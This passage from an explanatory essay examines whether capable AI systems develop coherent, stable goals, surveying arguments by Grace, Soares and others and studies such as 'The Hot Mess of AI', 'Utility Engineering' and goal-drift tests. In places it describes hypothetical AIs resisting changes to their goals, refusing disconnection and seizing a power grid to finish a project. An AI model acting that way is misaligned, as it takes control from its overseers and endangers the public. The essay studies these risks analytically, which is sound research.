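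In her AI example, an assistant buys its owner a gym membership for $5 a week. It upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, then accepts a $1 discount for giving up those classes. The owner now pays $6 for something no better than the $5 membership. If the assistant cares about its owner's money and can examine its own choices, it has a reason to change how it compares memberships.

Grace describes three ways this pressure could act. An agent may reform itself, its makers may design or select more coherent versions, and coherent agents may outcompete incoherent ones. She expects an agent that reforms itself to stay close to what it wanted before. If it would trade between 10 and 15 blue balls for a red one, it might settle on 12. It would then waste less, and so pursue its aims more forcefully.

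Nobody knows how strong the pressure toward coherence is. People have been under it for hundreds of thousands of years, and they still fail a simple test of consistency called the Allais paradox. Many people prefer a certain $1 million to a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing, but also prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. No utility function fits both choices. The second pair of options is the first pair with the same 89% chance of $1 million removed from each, which shouldn't reverse anyone's preference.

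The human record isn't conclusive, because AIs may be able to inspect and edit themselves much more easily than humans can. Grace notes that computers already do things that took biological and cultural evolution hundreds of thousands of years.

Some inconsistencies give an agent no reason of its own to correct them. An agent that always values red balls more highly on Tuesdays can act on that preference forever without contradicting itself. But an owner who values them equally every day may want to correct it when it overpays on a Tuesday. The example system's drives could be inconsistent in this way without any single copy noticing a problem. Whether the owner objects depends on what the system is for. A company that sells it to both hospitals and law firms may be glad that it behaves differently in each.

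### What a long task demands

A second argument is that difficult tasks require coherent goals. Such a task takes many actions, often in several fields and over a long time, and all of them have to serve the same end. A system that keeps changing its goal will never finish. On this view, minds are coherent because they must be to complete such tasks.

A simple calculation shows how demanding long tasks are. Suppose an AI has a fixed chance *p* of abandoning its aim at each step. Its chance of keeping the aim for *n* steps is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times:

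(1 − *p*)^*n*

| Chance of abandoning the aim at each step | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | 0.004% | Almost zero |
| 0.1% | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 0.01% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

An AI with a 0.1% chance of failing at each step completes a 1,000-step task 37% of the time. For an even chance of completing it, the risk per step must fall to about 0.07%. A task ten times as long requires a risk per step about ten times lower for the same odds. AI companies are trying to build these more reliable systems because they compete on time horizon, the length of task a model can complete at a given success rate.

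The calculation assumes that a lost aim never comes back. This is too strict for most work. A writer who spends an hour reading the news usually returns to her report. If the AI rereads its instructions and recovers nine times out of ten, the risk of losing the aim for good falls from 0.1% to 0.01% a step, and its chance of getting through 1,000 steps rises from 37% to 90%.

The correction can also come from outside the AI. A program might repeat the instructions every hour, or a second copy might check the work of the first. A construction firm can finish a bridge after every engineer who started it has left, because the drawings, contracts and managers keep the project on course. So the whole process that does the task needs to be coherent, but the individual minds in it may need much less coherence.

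Even where a single mind does everything, the argument supports only task coherence. One copy of the example system could negotiate a lease for a landlord while another negotiates for the tenant. Each copy would have to serve its client for weeks and resist the other's attempts to talk it out of its position. Both could do this very well without agreeing on what the rent should be. If every copy pursued the same ideal rent, at least one of the clients would probably be poorly represented.

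The copies could be said to share the goal of completing whatever task they have, but that is different from wanting to complete as many tasks as possible. A system that wanted to maximize completed tasks would look for more work, prefer easy assignments and object if its owner switched it off for the weekend. A system that merely completes each task it receives has no reason to do any of this. The calculation above doesn't distinguish between the two.

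The difference between task coherence and a coherent goal system matters less as tasks get larger. An AI that runs a multinational company for ten years has to coordinate hiring, lawsuits, research and finance, and nearly everything it does is part of the same job. Its task coherence would look much like a coherent goal system. This is the best case for the argument that difficult tasks require such a system, but it depends on how people divide up the work. A million copies that each spend a week on unrelated jobs can be just as skilled without ever having to stay coherent across so much work.

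A related argument is about competition among a system's drives. If some drives plan for the distant future and others respond only to the moment, the ones that plan have more opportunity to shape what the system becomes. They may restrain the others and negotiate with one another until the system has something like a single plan.

This might happen in a system that controls its own development. In today's systems, however, developers choose the training data and rewards, which may strengthen short-term drives much more than long-term ones. Short-term drives could also combine to block a drive that interferes with all of them. The process depends on who controls the changes to the system, and skill at hard tasks doesn't determine who that is.

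### Minds that remake themselves

Benson-Tilsen's third argument is about discovery. A highly capable mind must be able to create knowledge, and really new knowledge changes how the mind thinks as well as adding to what it knows. The mind's various aims then act on everything in it, including its methods, its concepts and the aims themselves. Only reflectively stable goals are likely to survive this.

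*The fraught voyage of aligned novelty* (Benson-Tilsen, writing as tsvibt, 2023) compares such a mind to Neurath's ship. The philosopher Otto Neurath likened human knowledge to a ship that sailors must rebuild at sea, plank by plank, while keeping it afloat. Some new ideas replace a single plank, while others affect so many parts of the mind that they change how it works as a whole. For instance, if a mind that once tolerated contradictions starts to reject them, even the sentences it already accepted change meaning.

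One objection is that a mind can learn a great deal without changing at this level. A Bayesian reasoner, which adjusts the probability of each hypothesis as evidence arrives, may replace all its opinions and still use the same rule for updating them. The reply is that nobody has written down a rule that captures everything a mind does when it invents a new concept, so the parts we now regard as fixed may change. But this doesn't show that every part will change, and a very capable mind might have little reason to keep rebuilding itself completely.

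Even if the argument is right and deep change is unavoidable, it shows only that a capable mind's early goals won't last, not that the mind needed stable goals to make its discoveries. The mind first becomes capable, its capability then produces deep changes, and those changes remove whatever can't survive them. At the start of this process, the mind is already highly capable and its goals are still unstable.

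To reach the stronger conclusion, we would have to show that unstable goals prevent discovery. Discovery does require some goals to last. A mathematician would not solve a problem if she lost interest in it whenever she learned a new concept, but she can solve it while changing her mind about religion, money and whether to have children. Scientists whose ultimate aims differed and often changed have transformed human thought several times.

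tsvibt is mainly concerned with what an outside observer can know. If we don't know which properties of a mind can be reflectively stable, we can't be confident that a given one will remain. A mind that wanted one thing and nothing else would be easier to predict in at least one respect. We might not be able to follow its reasoning, but we would know what it was aiming for, just as we can expect a perfect chess program to win any winning position without knowing its moves.

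If the example system's weights stay fixed and each copy forgets its work at the end of a job, new ideas can't build up inside it for long, but if it keeps learning, its drives may be very different a year later.

### Why capability and coherence can come apart

People do different things to become capable than to become coherent. A young surgeon who wants to get better practises operations, reads about difficult cases and finds a good teacher. To work out what she wants from life, she might take a month off, keep a diary or try another career. Her training is mostly learning about the world, while settling her aims requires her to learn about herself and then change, and the two compete for her limited time.

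Suppose an agent has 100 hours and conflicts among its motives waste 30% of its working time. If it works for all 100 hours, it gets 70 useful hours. If it spends the first 10 hours sorting out its motives and cuts the waste to 15%, it gets 90 × 0.85, or 76.5. If it spends another 10 hours and cuts the waste only to 10%, it gets 80 × 0.9, or 72. It does best to stop sorting out its motives after 10 hours, even though some conflicts remain.

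With 1,000 hours ahead of it, the agent gets 841.5 useful hours from the first plan and 882 from the second, so the extra reflection is worthwhile. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate how an agent can have good reason to become more coherent and still stop well short of a single consistent goal. They also illustrate why an agent with a longer future has more reason to keep reflecting.

The task is harder because children and language models both absorb an enormous number of habits from other people before they can examine any of them. Many of these habits operate only in particular situations, and the person or model can't easily see how they work. Some people spend their whole lives trying to resolve their inner conflicts and accomplish little else.

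However, this comparison uses a demanding idea of coherence. In a more modest sense, being coherent means not undermining your own aims. Someone who wants money, friends and plenty of sleep can be coherent if she doesn't keep sacrificing all three for nothing. Highly successful people mostly manage this, at least when they have a clear aim such as building a business, and they probably learn it through their work. This kind of coherence does seem to increase with practical ability, but it is compatible with having many separate aims and changing them over time.

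The blogger nostalgebraist similarly argues in *Why assume AGIs will optimize for fixed goals* that an AGI's ability to do tasks comes from its skills rather than from a fixed goal. Writers on AI risk often picture an AGI as a collection of skills inside a "wrapper", a permanent outer process that uses them to pursue one goal. Even in that picture, a paperclip maximiser that plays chess well does so because of its chess ability, since wanting paperclips doesn't help it choose which piece to move.

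Humans became far more capable than other apes without having one permanent goal. Our goals change, and we often welcome the change. nostalgebraist asks why an AGI couldn't also reason and plan across many fields without a permanent goal. The argument that an agent will protect its goal doesn't answer this, because it applies only to an agent that already has a permanent goal.

One answer is that an agent with a steady goal has more influence on the future than one that keeps changing direction. An agent whose goals change every month can see this too, and may want to make its goals permanent. But each month's version would want to preserve its own goals, so the agent could always agree that stability is useful and still never become stable.

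*Contra “Strong Coherence”*, a post by the forum writer DragonGod, goes further and suggests that strong coherence may be unnatural for intelligent systems in our world. DragonGod defines a strongly coherent agent as one whose final goals never change, so that its decisions approximately maximise one fixed utility function. Humans and other animals don't work this way. For instance, evolution selected mammals for leaving descendants, but they value play and friendship for their own sake. DragonGod therefore prefers to describe values as context-dependent influences on decisions, which grow stronger when they lead to reward.

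DragonGod calls all this low-confidence speculation and asks for experiments to test whether systems become more coherent as they grow. The evidence from animals is also limited, since no animal has been able to redesign its own brain. But that evidence rules out the claim that general intelligence always requires a fixed final goal.

A more serious objection in the discussion below the post is that an agent without a fixed goal could still build an agent that has one. Humans are already designing minds unlike their own, and a messy AI could do the same without changing itself, as Agent-4 does in *AI 2027*. DragonGod replies that nobody knows how to design a competent utility maximiser, because developers find capable systems by searching for them through training. The objector thinks a capable AI could learn how within a few years at most. Nobody has evidence on this yet, but the objection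 assumes that the messy AI would already be capable enough to build such an agent.

### Relative and absolute coherence

Part of this dispute comes from people using the word "coherence" in two ways. Relative coherence is how well an agent coordinates its parts, compared with what it could achieve by rearranging them slightly. Absolute coherence is an agent's ability to bring many parts together for one task.

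A bakery with two owners may have excellent relative coherence because they rarely duplicate each other's work and a small change to the rota wouldn't help much. A supermarket chain with 10,000 employees may have much less. Its buyers order bread that its shops can't sell, and two departments may be paying for the same software. But if the bakery uses 95% of its effort well and the chain uses 60%, the bakery has the useful work of 1.9 people and the chain has that of 6,000, so only the chain can deliver fresh bread to a thousand towns by morning.

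Learning can also make an agent more capable while lowering its relative coherence, because the agent can gain knowledge faster than it organises it. A student who memorises a chapter of theorems can now solve the exercises, but she may not see how the theorems relate to what she already knew, or recognise a problem in another subject where one of them would help.

The claim that difficult tasks require coherence is almost true by definition if it means absolute coherence. If it means relative coherence, it is doubtful, because a brilliant but disorganised agent can waste a great deal of effort and still beat a well-organised mediocre one. Neither kind of coherence requires a single goal. The bakery's owners may disagree about whether to expand, and the supermarket chain's employees certainly don't share one ultimate goal.

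The example system must have high absolute coherence, at least within each job, to finish expert work, but its relative coherence across jobs could be quite low. Researchers who test whether smarter models are less of a "hot mess" therefore need to specify which kind they are measuring.

### Expecting the first powerful minds to be messy

Some people who expect AI to cause a catastrophe think it will become capable before it has coherent goals. One is Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an organisation known for its warnings about AI. MIRI's *What I mean by “alignment is in large part about making cognition aimable at all”* (2023) gives his view that the first minds people build will by default be "a terrible spaghetti-code mess", with no separate place where a goal is stored and no single purpose that the rest of the mind serves. He expects that what they eventually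 do will depend on how they resolve their internal tensions.

Soares thinks the main problem is to build a mind that has anything like a stable "goal slot". He wrote this to correct readers who thought he believed that every practical AI would have such a slot, and that the main problem was to put the right goal in it. MIRI used to illustrate the problem by asking how one could build an AI that maximises the amount of diamond in the world. People often suggested training methods that might make an AI care somewhat about diamonds in some settings. Soares thinks these suggestions miss the point, because such an AI could still end up pursuing something else once it began to reflect.

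Soares thinks that by the time an AI is fully superintelligent, it will have resolved many of its internal conflicts and will at least behave as if it had one goal. He doesn't expect this to help its developers, because by then the AI won't let them change the goal. A reader of the essay's forum version (So8res 2023, *Alignment is mostly about making cognition aimable at all*) asked why he expects this, since humans, the only general intelligences so far, seem to remain uncertain about their goals. Soares doesn't argue for the prediction in the essay, and he warns at the beginning that he wrote it only to clarify his position.

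Soares and nostalgebraist can both accept that a system like the one in the example could exist, but they disagree about what would happen to it later and how reassuring its lack of a fixed goal is. nostalgebraist thinks an AGI without a fixed goal might be morally uncertain and open to persuasion, as many people are. Such an AGI could still replace humans as the dominant species. That would be bad, but it might not be the certain disaster that a powerful AI with the wrong permanent goal would be.

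Soares notes that even a messy AI will usually seem to be pursuing some objective if it is powerful enough to force the future into a narrow range of outcomes. Such an AI could do great damage before it settled on its ultimate goals. For example, it might take over a country's power grid to finish a research project, then lose interest in the project a month later.

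## Measurements of coherence and goal drift in capable models

Soares and nostalgebraist disagree about minds nobody has built yet, but existing AI models provide some evidence on whether coherence grows with capability. Researchers have run the same model many times on one question, asked models to choose between pairs of outcomes, and followed agents through long tasks. Their results seem to conflict, largely because they used the word "coherence" for most of the different things they measured.

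### What people think of smarter minds

The machine learning researcher Sohl-Dickstein (2023) used a small survey in an early attempt to measure the link between intelligence and coherence. He doubted that smarter machines would pursue their goals more single-mindedly, because humans seem to be the smartest creatures on Earth and they constantly undermine their own plans. He proposed the "hot mess theory of intelligence", the idea that more intelligent agents tend to behave less coherently.

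He recruited 14 people he knew with research experience in neuroscience, machine learning or both. Four of them listed 60 AI models, non-human organisms, well-known people and institutions in total. Five people sorted all 60 by intelligence, and six sorted them by coherence. Nobody sorted by both, and he didn't tell them his theory, so they had little reason to make the rankings fit it.

Among living creatures, organisations and AI models alike, those that ranked higher for intelligence tended to rank lower for coherence. The AI models also ranked as far less coherent than living creatures of similar intelligence.

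The people who sorted by intelligence largely agreed with one another, but those who sorted by coherence often didn't. This may be because Sohl-Dickstein phrased the coherence question in three ways. He asked how well a single fixed utility function explains the entity's behaviour, how well the behaviour fits a consistent set of goals, and how far the entity avoids being a "hot mess of self-undermining behavior". A thermostat does very well on the first two because it has only one thing to do. Google does badly on them because it has thousands of projects, even if they rarely conflict.

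The survey question combines three of the five properties of stable motives: consistent preferences, persistence and unity across contexts. The answers are also people's opinions about these properties, and smart animals may seem incoherent only because people can't follow their plans. Sohl-Dickstein suggests that crows may be as coherent as sea anemones, but that we understand less of what crows do. He calls the survey a pilot and its results suggestive, not definitive.

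He nevertheless took it as a reason to worry less about a superhuman AI that relentlessly pursues the wrong goal. A comment in the discussion thread *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment* finds that this argument needs the extra premise that a stronger agent can harm a weaker one only if it is also more coherent. This premise is false. A roundworm may well be more coherent than a human, but orcas have much more to fear from humans than from roundworms. In *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, Jakub suggests asking how much influence a system has on its surroundings rather than how coherent it is.

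Sohl-Dickstein allows for this possibility. He estimates an agent's effective capability by multiplying its total capability by the fraction it uses coherently. If an AI becomes ten times as capable while that fraction falls from 80% to 40%, it is still five times as effective as before.

### Bias and variance

Sohl-Dickstein later helped replace these opinions with tests of AI models. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) ran models at least 30 times on each question and divided the models' errors into bias and variance. Bias is error that is the same every time, and variance is error that changes between runs. If a model names Sydney as the capital of Australia 30 times out of 30, its error is all bias. If it names a different city almost every time, its error is mostly variance.

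Hägele and colleagues define error incoherence as the share of the total error that comes from variance:

error = bias² + variance

error incoherence = variance / error

A value of 0 means the model always fails in the same way, and a value of 1 means its failures have no consistent direction.

The programming tasks give the simplest example. Hägele and colleagues ran each program through a set of tests and recorded a 1 for each pass and a 0 for each failure. The table shows what their formula gives for a single test when a model attempts the task 30 times.

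| Runs that pass | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 of 30 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.9 |
| 15 of 30 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 3 of 30 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.09 | 0.1 |
| None | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |

For a single test, error incoherence equals the pass rate, so the model in the table that nearly always succeeds has the highest incoherence, and a model that never succeeds has none. With many tests, the ratio is an average of the pass rates that gives more weight to the tests the model fails most often. It describes what a model's failures are like, not how common they are.

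For multiple-choice questions, Hägele and colleagues mainly used a different formula, based on the probabilities a model assigns to the answer choices. They also tried other formulas and found similar patterns.

The researchers tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and several sizes of the open model Qwen3. The tasks were difficult science questions, general-knowledge questions, 500 programming problems, and questions about attitudes that matter for AI safety, such as a model's attitude to being disconnected. They did the research in the summer of 2025, so these models are well behind the best ones of late 2026.

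### Longer reasoning, harder questions and larger models

The clearest finding is that, on every kind of task, the share of a model's error that came from variance grew as the model reasoned more or took more actions. On the programming problems, o3-mini's error incoherence started lowest and rose most steeply, while o4-mini's started higher and rose more slowly.

Hägele and colleagues found that error incoherence went up on programming problems that took more actions, where models also failed more of the tests. The quirk in the table doesn't explain this increase, because for a single test, a lower pass rate makes error incoherence go down.

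Hägele and colleagues also checked whether difficulty was the real cause, since models usually reason for longer about harder questions. For each question, they compared the attempts that were longer than the median with those that were shorter. Both groups were right about equally often, but the longer attempts had much higher error incoherence.

*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* offers a different explanation of why models' errors are less consistent after long reasoning. For many questions, a long chain of plausible reasoning can justify more of the possible answers than a short one can, so wrong answers would vary more after long reasoning, whichever model was used. Hägele and colleagues suggest instead that small random deviations build up over a long run unless something corrects them. Their experiment fits both explanations. It shows that long reasoning and inconsistent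 errors go together, but not that the models are losing track of anything.

The results for model size are mixed. Among the Qwen3 models, which have up to 32 billion weights, the larger ones were more accurate at every level of difficulty and made more consistent errors on easy general-knowledge questions. On the hardest questions, error incoherence stayed level or rose with size, though the trend was noisy. Two other model families showed much the same pattern, except that the Llama 3 models showed no such rise on the hardest general-knowledge questions.

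Hägele and colleagues also trained very small networks, with between 47,000 and 5 million weights, on an artificial task: imitating a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. Bias and variance both fell as the networks got larger, but bias fell much faster. The networks learned where the lowest point was sooner than they learned to reach it reliably. In all the networks, variance made up a growing share of the error as the steps went on. The smaller networks eventually could no longer follow the program's path and stopped making progress.

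Averaging a model's answers over many runs can remove much of the variance. When Hägele and colleagues averaged up to 32 of o4-mini's answers to each science question, variance was inversely proportional to the number of answers. If bias² is 0.04 and variance is 0.16, the total error is 0.20 and error incoherence is 0.8. Averaging 16 independent answers cuts the variance to 0.01, which lowers the total error to 0.05 and error incoherence to 0.2.

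The example system could use some of its million copies this way whenever they can compare answers before anyone acts on them. Averaging is much less useful once a copy has deleted a database or signed a contract. It also doesn't reduce bias, which all the copies share.

Of the five properties, error incoherence is the closest to a measure of unity across contexts, but the contexts are very similar. The question stays the same, and only the random choices in the model's output and sometimes the worked examples in its instructions change. A system could have one steady but unwanted aim in laboratories and another in long jobs, and still have low error incoherence in each setting. A researcher who tested the settings separately would find consistent failures in both and could miss the conflict between the two aims.

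Most of the errors also have little to do with motives. A model that gets a chemistry question wrong may not know the answer. The safety questions are more relevant. On one question about being disconnected, Claude Sonnet 4 switched between the two possible answers on almost every attempt. But Hägele and colleagues chose this example because its variance was among the highest in their data, so it isn't typical.

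### The dispute over "The Hot Mess of AI"

In a blog post about the research, Hägele and colleagues suggest that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than the pursuit of a goal nobody trained for. They imagine an AI that means to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down.

In the LessWrong post *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, RobertM objects that readers will take "incoherence" in its ordinary sense. He imagines a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. Nearly all of its tiny error comes from variance, so it counts as extremely incoherent, but it might still be able to pursue a goal its owners would hate.

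He also thinks the paper emphasises the wrong results about size. In most of the experiments, he says, error incoherence stayed the same or fell as models got larger. Among the Gemma 3 models, for example, it fell with size on four of five groups of questions and rose slightly only on the hardest group. The small networks in the valley fail because they lack the ability to follow the path. He thinks this is almost no evidence about a superintelligence that has the ability but wants something else.

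One of the researchers replied that the term had caused a lot of confusion and that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be more precise. The researcher mentioned two other kinds of coherence that the experiments didn't study: how few errors a model makes and whether its errors within a single run resemble each other.

Sohl-Dickstein apologised for the blog post, parts of which he called sloppy, but defended the paper. He argues that AI companies work hard to reduce the total number of errors but do little to affect whether the remaining errors come from bias or variance. A very capable model could therefore still fail inconsistently. He would also prefer the model in RobertM's example to one with a large bias, because if it pursued an unwanted goal, it would be less likely to pursue the same one in every instance or for long.

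Sohl-Dickstein points out that error incoherence increased with intelligence in two of the three settings the paper compares, but those two are his 2023 survey and the experiment with tiny networks. The third setting, the only one with real language models, gave the mixed result. Hägele and colleagues have since revised the blog post, which now describes the relationship as inconsistent.

RobertM is right that these experiments can't show what a superintelligence would want, but they are evidence against the assumption that making a model larger will automatically make its mistakes more consistent. He accepts that the paper could have honestly reported the finding about length.

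### Fitting a utility function to a model's choices

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) reached what looks like the opposite conclusion. They studied models' stated preferences and found that larger models have more coherent preferences.

"Utility Engineering" measured models' preferences with forced choices. The researchers described two outcomes to a model, asked which state of the world it would prefer, and told it to answer only "A" or "B". Their list had 500 outcomes, such as the model itself receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They tested 23 models, 18 of them open and 5 proprietary. Since 500 outcomes make 124,750 possible pairs, they used a procedure that selects the most informative pairs to ask about next.

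A model may answer the same question differently on different occasions, so Mazeika and colleagues recorded how often it chose each outcome. They then fitted a Thurstonian model, named after the psychologist Louis Thurstone, in which the value of each outcome varies randomly around an average. If outcomes x and y have average values μ(x) and μ(y) and variances σ²(x) and σ²(y), the chance of choosing x is:

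P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

Here Φ converts a number into a probability using the bell curve. Suppose x and y have average values of 1.5 and 0.5, and each has a variance of 0.5. The number inside the brackets is then 1, so the model should choose x about 84% of the time. If one set of values accurately predicts choices that the researchers didn't use to fit it, the model's choices are close to what a single utility function would produce.

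Mazeika and colleagues also looked for circular preferences like the pizza eater's. They picked groups of three outcomes and estimated the chance that a model's preferences among them formed a circle. If a model chose between each pair at random, the chance would be 25%. For the largest models, it was below 1%. More capable models also had stronger preferences and kept them more often when the wording of a comparison changed.

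*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives (2026)* repeats the procedure on seven newer models, including GPT-5.4-mini, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi K2.5, for preferences about religions, animals, countries and policies. The fitted values predicted an average of 94.4% of the choices held back for testing, and at least 88.9% for every model and subject. A small model, Qwen3.5-9B, averaged 93.6%, close to the others, so a model apparently doesn't have to be large to have a consistent ranking on narrow subjects like these.

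These experiments are good evidence that language models' stated preference rankings contain few contradictions, but they don't show that the rankings guide what models do. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* compares the rankings with behaviour and argues that there is a gap between them.

Even perfectly consistent answers would be weak evidence that a model endorses its preferences, since a smoker who would gladly lose her craving may still choose a cigarette every time.

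### The effects of wording and order

Forced choices can also make preferences look more definite than they are. *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models (2026)*, a study of models' tastes in films, explains that developers usually train models to avoid value judgements, so an open question often gets a cautious non-answer. A forced choice prevents such non-answers, but it also prevents the model from saying that it has no view or that the choice depends on the circumstances.

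This matters for the preferential gaps that Thornley described. If a model chooses the Fabergé egg half the time and the wedding album the other half, it may be indifferent between them or unable to compare them. A researcher could find out which by adding a dollar to the egg, as in Thornley's example.

The order of the options causes a similar problem. Mazeika and colleagues asked about each pair in both orders and combined the answers, so a model that always answered "A" would count as indifferent between every pair of outcomes. This is reasonable if the model chooses by position only when it has no preference. But a user who asks the question once gets an answer that depends on the order, and the fitted utility function doesn't show this.

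Other researchers have found that models' answers often depend on how questions are worded and how options are ordered. *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models* cites work from 2024 in which models answered less consistently after researchers swapped the options or negated a statement. It also cites a 2025 study by Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, who compared models' values with those of different cultures and got very different scores when they changed the format or phrasing of the questions. *Implementing Rational Choice Functions with LLMs (2025)*, which is about models that choose on a user's behalf, reports that recent models can be very sensitive to the wording of instructions and the order in which objects appear.

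Numerical answers are even less consistent. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, asked six models for judgements about flights, apartments and hotels, such as how much a particular person would pay for one. They found large, persistent inconsistencies that no single utility function could reproduce.

This doesn't contradict the finding about rankings. For example, a model might say that someone would pay $40 more for hotel A than for B, and $30 more for B than for C, but only $50 more for A than for C. The order of the hotels is consistent, but the amounts aren't, because $40 and $30 add up to $70. Ford and colleagues also asked the models to estimate another person's preferences, so the errors may come from poor estimates rather than conflicts in the models' own motives.

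A model could therefore rank outcomes consistently under one format, change some of its rankings under another, and provide no measure of how strongly it prefers one outcome to another. Such preferences might be enough for an AI that only has to choose the better of two plans, but an AI that has to decide how much safety to give up for a faster result would have more trouble, because it also needs consistent strengths of preference.

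### Personas

Researchers often study a model's persona by giving it a personality questionnaire. *Style over Story (2025)*, a study of models' preferences about stories, cites evidence that the results can shift when researchers make irrelevant changes to the prompt. Such shifts are a reason to doubt the questionnaire. The model may have no stable persona, or it may have one that the questionnaire fails to detect.

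In the experiment described earlier, further training on new self-descriptions changed models' choices about being modified or replaced. That experiment is more informative in one respect, because what a model has learned about itself is relevant to those choices. But both kinds of experiment rely on what a model says. To measure unity across contexts, researchers would have to compare the model's conduct in conversations, research and unmonitored work, as the description of the example system does.

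### Keeping to a goal during long tasks

Some critics find the hot mess theory hard to take seriously because AI companies are competing, with considerable success, to build agents that stay on course for longer. The usual measure is METR's 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do a task that the model has an even chance of completing. In METR's table of January 2026, it was 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. METR corrected its method in March 2026, which lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20%.

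METR later put the horizon of an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at at least 16 hours. It warns that its current tasks can't reliably measure anything above 16 hours, so we can't tell from this figure how much further the best models have progressed.

Such results put a limit on how often a model loses its aim. If it completes half of its 16-hour tasks, it can't have lost its aim for good in more than half of them. The share is probably lower, because models also fail through lack of skill. Time horizons therefore provide evidence of task coherence, which is persistence through one job. They don't measure whether the model has the same aims in its next job or would approve of them on reflection.

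The 80% time horizon is stricter than the 50% horizon and always shorter. If a model's risk of failure were the same in every hour of work, its 80% horizon would be about a third of its 50% horizon. A model with a 50% chance of completing a 12-hour task would then have an 80% chance of completing a task of just under four hours. An employer who needs reliable work will care more about the 80% horizon. The UK's AI Security Institute estimated in May 2026 that the 80% horizon was doubling about every four months.

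Longer horizons are compatible with the findings of Hägele and colleagues, because a model can fail less often while its remaining failures become more varied. For example, a model that once failed 60 tasks in 100, 40 of them in the same way, might now fail 20, 5 of them in the same way. It would be much more reliable even though its failures had less in common.

A time horizon doesn't show why an agent failed, so researchers who study goal drift test directly whether an agent keeps its goal under pressure. In 2025, Rauno Arike and colleagues gave language-model agents an explicit goal in their instructions, then exposed them to competing objectives as they worked. The best agent, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with extra supporting software, kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens (roughly the length of a novel) in the hardest setting, but all the models drifted to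 some extent.

Arike and colleagues also found that drift correlated with a growing tendency to repeat patterns as the context filled up. An agent that has spent many steps on a competing objective may continue because it is repeating its recent actions, much as someone might drive towards the office out of habit on a day off. It would then have failed to keep to its original goal without deciding to adopt a new one. Rereading its instructions might correct this, but would not correct an agent that had come to reject its original goal.

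The experiment covers goals that people assign for a task, and it is less clear whether models have aims that extend beyond the task. One view is that they just try to carry out each instruction. They don't look for more work or try to persuade users to give them any, as they might if they liked completing tasks for its own sake. But some researchers who tested OpenAI's o3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet argue that neither confusion nor obedience to instructions can fully explain what the models did, and think the explanation must include preferences about what happens after the task. If they are right, time horizons and tests of assigned goals miss part of what models pursue.

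### Whether a model would keep its motives

These experiments measured consistency, persistence and a limited kind of unity. None of them tested reflective stability, which means that a model endorses its motives and would keep them even if it could change them.

Hägele and colleagues came close by asking models safety questions from a collection that includes some about whether a model would accept changes to its training objectives. A model that answers yes may be repeating what its developers trained it to say, and one that answers no would not necessarily try to prevent the changes. In the experiment where models rewrote their own prompts, they actually made changes, and some of their stated values lasted. But a prompt only partly determines a model's behaviour, and the weights did not change.

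A direct test would start by observing how a model behaves in several settings. Suppose researchers find that it prioritizes speed over caution when writing code, but does the reverse when reviewing code. They could show it these results and let it choose the training data for a small successor. They could then train the successor on that data and observe whether it favors speed or caution in the same settings.

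If the successor turned out less cautious, the model might have wanted that, or it might have chosen the data badly. To tell these apart, the researchers could ask the model beforehand to predict the successor's behavior, and treat a large difference between the prediction and the outcome as a sign of a mistake. They would also have to convince the model that its choice would have real effects, because it might choose differently if it thought it was being tested.

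They would also need to repeat the experiment from different starting points. An instance that had just written code might choose different data from one that had just reviewed code, as in the earlier example with successors A and B.

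## How unsettled motives change when an AI is fast and copied

If the example system tried to resolve its conflicting drives, it could do so in far less calendar time than a person would need. A million copies could try at once, and they might not all reach the same result.

### A year of reflection in a week

At 50 times human speed, a copy can do a year's worth of human thinking about its motives in about a week (365 ÷ 50 days) if it thinks about nothing else. Its owner would probably want it to do other work, such as drafting contracts, so the table also shows how long the same reflection takes if it gets only part of the copy's time.

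| Reflection needed, in years of human thinking | All of the copy's time | 10% of its time | 1% of its time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.3 days | 73 days | 2 years |
| 10 | 73 days | 2 years | 20 years |
| 30 | 7 months | 6 years | 60 years |

People rarely think about their motives full time. A lawyer who wanted a partnership at thirty might take ten years to decide she would rather teach. If she spent an hour a week on the question, that would be about 520 hours of thought, which a copy could match in under 11 hours. But she would also have practised law for those ten years, and she couldn't have learned how that life felt just by thinking about it. A copy that needs to see how its choices turn out must also wait for the results.

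The AI also has to remember its conclusions. If every copy starts afresh after a week-long job, no line of thought can last longer than the equivalent of about a year of human thinking. Some changes in motive may also require new weights, and the model's speed of thought doesn't shorten a training run.

A shorter unstable period may be no safer than a longer one. If a copy needs ten years' worth of thought before its motives settle, it may make as many decisions before then as a slow system would, but its developers have only weeks to notice a problem. If a safety team takes a month to investigate a worrying change, each copy gets more than four years of thinking time during the investigation.

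### What the copies have in common

The copies start with the same weights but work in different contexts. One may spend a week helping a hospital shorten its waiting lists while another helps a landlord evict tenants. If both then reflected on their work, they could reach different conclusions.

Averaging across copies may not cancel out such differences, because copies of one model often make the same error at the same time. The earlier calculation with 16 answers assumed that the errors were independent. Suppose a software company asks the system how many hours of testing a new program needs. The right answer is 100, but over many occasions the copies' answers average 80, so their bias is a shortfall of 20 hours. Single answers vary around 80, with a variance σ² of 100.

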